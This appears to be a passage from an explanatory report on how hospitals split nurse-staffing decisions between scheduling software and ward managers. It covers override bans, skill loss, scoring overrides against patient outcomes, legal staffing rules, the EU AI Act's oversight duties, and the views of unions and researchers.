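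But a manager can't fix a bad roster on the morning of the shift. In all six organisations, there were rarely enough staff to fill the planned rosters. Their emergency plans allowed them to close a ward or unit, but the researchers found no example of this. If software plans too few nurses and managers always find a way to cope, the shortage may never show up as a fault in the plan. The hospital should therefore take same-day repairs into account when planning the next roster. For example, a ward that borrows a nurse on six Sundays out of eight needs another nurse on Sundays.

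The evidence here describes common practice but doesn't show that it is best. None of the studies compared this division with one in which software also recommends same-day changes.

### No override

Under the strictest arrangement, software decides and nobody on the ward can change the result. This is easiest to justify when decisions are small, frequent and easy to reverse, and when managers use overrides mostly to protect their own area. It also applies the same rules to everyone, which matters to nurses whose managers give the best shifts to friends.

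At the car-parts retailer, banning overrides for mature products would have raised profits. The hospital studies here contain no comparable evidence. HCA nurses describe something close to a ban on overrides, but HCA disputes their account and hasn't published the records that would settle the dispute.

Errors can spread much further when managers cannot override the software. A manager with poor judgement harms one ward, while a staffing target that is too low harms every ward that uses it, on the same night. The hospital also gets less warning, because overrides are often the first sign that a target is wrong.

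Software could block any roster with fewer nurses than a legal or agreed minimum, but let managers add nurses above it. This is easier to defend than a ban on all changes because it prevents the most dangerous ones without assuming that the software can calculate exactly how many nurses a ward needs.

### Managers who seldom plan

All of these arrangements depend on somebody being able to take over when the software fails. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is doubtful in "Ironies of Automation", her 1983 paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft. She pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate.

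People lose skills they rarely use. Yet an operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than somebody who does the job every day. Monitoring doesn't keep her in practice, and few people can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also warned that early automated systems can look safer than they are, because the people supervising them learned to do the work by hand and their successors won't have that experience.

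If a network failure shuts down a hospital's scheduling system two days before a roster is due, a manager who built rosters by hand for ten years can still produce one, though the work will be slow and unpleasant. Her successor, who has only ever approved rosters, may not know where to start or which nurses can take charge.

Dividing decisions by expected error could make this worse, because a manager who sees only difficult shifts gradually loses her sense of what an ordinary one needs. In the four-shift example, if lack of practice raises her 20-minute error on Saturday from 0.8 to 1.2, the software becomes the better choice for that shift too, and she gets even less practice.

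Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. Practice needn't take much time. By HCA's 2023 figures, its software saves a manager 9 to 19 hours a month, so building one roster a year by hand would use up about a twelfth of the yearly saving. On one shift in ten, managers could also write down their own staffing number before they see the software's. That would supply the unaided decisions that McLaughlin and Spiess's method requires.

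Bainbridge's paper is an argument from other industries. None of the staffing studies here measured whether managers lose planning skill, or how fast.

### Scoring overrides against outcomes

To find out whether its managers' overrides help, a hospital needs a more detailed log than most keep. As well as the forecast, the recommendation and the actual staffing, it should record the software version, when the manager saw the recommendation, and the staffing number she had in mind before seeing it.

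The simplest way to score an override is to compare the software's number and the manager's with the ward's need as measured afterwards. Suppose the software recommends six nurses, the manager changes this to eight, and a later assessment finds that the patients needed seven. If the penalty is 3 for each missing nurse and 1 for each spare one, the software's number gets a penalty of 3 and the manager's gets 1. The override scores the difference, +2. The hospital can then average the scores for each kind of reason and see, for example, whether overrides for expected admissions score higher than those for "busy ward".

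This method scores both numbers on the same shift, although only one took effect. It still depends on an imperfect measure of need, so someone who doesn't know about the override should assess it.

Using patient outcomes avoids that problem, but the hospital sees only what happened under the staffing it used. Comparing shifts on which managers followed the advice with those on which they overrode it is unfair, as the invented figures below show.

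| Shifts | Share of all shifts | Care left undone if nobody may override | Care left undone if the manager may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary; she follows the advice | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Difficult; she overrides it | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 14% | 9% |

Nurses leave care undone on 25% of the shifts with overrides and 5% of the others. Overriding therefore appears to make missed care five times as likely, although it halved the rate on the difficult shifts. The comparison is misleading because the manager overrode the software on shifts she expected to be difficult, when nurses were already more likely to leave care undone.

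Randomisation solves this, as it would in Amazon's warehouses. The hospital could allow overrides on a random half of shifts and compare *all* the shifts in one half with all those in the other, including those on which nobody wanted to change anything. In the example, the difference is 5 percentage points. Because managers override on one shift in five, the average effect of an override is

$$\frac{14\%-9\%}{20\%}=25\text{ percentage points},$$

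which matches the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 630 shifts in each half. Ten wards with two shifts a day would supply them in about nine weeks, or somewhat longer because shifts on the same ward resemble each other.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest randomising the software's recommendations, since few hospitals would, or should, forbid managers to call for help on randomly chosen nights. When the software rates six nurses and seven as almost equally good, it could choose between them at random, and the manager could still override the choice. The hospital would then compare outcomes on nights when the software recommended six with those on nights when it recommended seven, whatever the manager did. This would show the effect of the recommendation. By also accounting for how often the recommendation changed the staffing, the hospital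 could estimate the effect of the seventh nurse.

That last calculation works only if the recommendation affects patients solely by changing the number of nurses. If disputing a recommendation takes the manager away from the ward for half an hour, the estimate will include the harm from her absence. Hospitals should use the results mainly to improve the system. Twenty overrides a year are too few to score a manager reliably, and a manager who fears a bad score may stop raising concerns.

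### What the rules require

In Wales, the Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act 2016 covers adult medical and surgical wards and children's wards. Allen and colleagues (2025) report that the statutory guidance gives professional judgement equal weight with workload data and quality indicators, and that hospitals must state what priority they gave to each. The guidance lists factors to consider, such as staff experience, ward layout, patient turnover and the effect of temporary staff. Even so, directors tended to trust the numbers more than professional judgement.

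England relies on policy guidance, which treats judgement mainly as a way to interpret the staffing tool's result and warns that decisions based only on judgement are subjective. Many of its recommendations are compulsory in practice because the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, can enforce them. Neither country sets a maximum number of patients per nurse.

California's mandatory minimum nurse-to-patient ratios took effect in 2004. Hospitals must meet them at all times, including during breaks. A licensed nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care, four in an emergency department and five on a general medical or surgical ward. A ward with 24 patients therefore needs at least five nurses, and neither software nor a manager may schedule fewer. Hospitals must also assess acuity and add staff when patients need more care than the minimum provides. The ratios protect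 patients from software that sets staffing too low, but they don't establish whether the minimum is enough for a particular shift.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the software itself, imposing extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that manage workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a high-risk shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, how often they accept extra work and managers' ratings, then assigns the best shifts to those ranked highest. A system that assigns tasks only by availability and professional qualifications isn't high-risk on that ground.

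A nurse roster may still qualify because the draft also covers decisions that affect the terms of employment, such as refusing leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours. Rostering software could do both using only availability data. Minor daily decisions, such as when somebody takes lunch, aren't covered. The draft doesn't discuss moving a nurse to another ward for a shift, which could be covered or not depending on the nurse's contract.

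The Commission's draft guidelines still treat a system as high-risk when a person formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the software's output. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) adds that a system doesn't qualify for the exemption for minor tasks if it profiles workers, for example by predicting their reliability. A hospital may therefore fall under the stricter rules if its software learns which nurses usually agree to extra shifts.

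Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. Separately, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. A complete ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with these duties, but a central office with the right powers might satisfy them even if ward managers couldn't change any shifts.

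None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for high-risk systems of this kind. The guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that consultation on them closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

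### What unions, hospital operators and researchers want

Nursing unions object mainly to losing clinical authority. Bot Mutiny quotes Amber Retzloff, a Florida nurse and leader in National Nurses United, as saying that HCA is "letting AI dictate" and that "we are overriding clinical judgment". In her view, the software is overriding the nurses. Unions increasingly try to settle who has that authority in their contracts. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reported in November that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had won protections on AI in their contract.

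Hospital operators such as HCA reply that people are still in charge and that staff help to shape the tools. Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, HCA and the Mayo Clinic influence which AI their employers invest in and how the tools work.

Researchers disagree about what the main problem is. Raghu and colleagues think that deciding which cases to automate may now bring larger gains than making predictions more accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess want designers to study how people respond to advice. Both groups treat the division of work as something to optimise against an agreed measure of success.

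Allen and colleagues start from the unequal power of the people involved. They want nurses to learn to explain their judgement to people outside the profession, and organisations to learn more about what happens on wards. Several of the hospitals they studied worked hard to make ward nurses understand the organisation's problems, but none worked as hard to understand the problems on the wards. Wells and Park go further and analyse scheduling software as a matter of corporate power. They write that nurses have "unexpectedly found themselves on the frontlines of the AI industry".

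These positions lead to different tests of the same arrangement. Suppose a hospital divides shifts between software and managers by expected error, and average staffing improves, but nurses can no longer reach anyone who can change a roster. By Raghu and colleagues' formula, that would be a success unless the definition of error included the nurses' loss. A union would probably call it a failure, even if the forecasts became more accurate.
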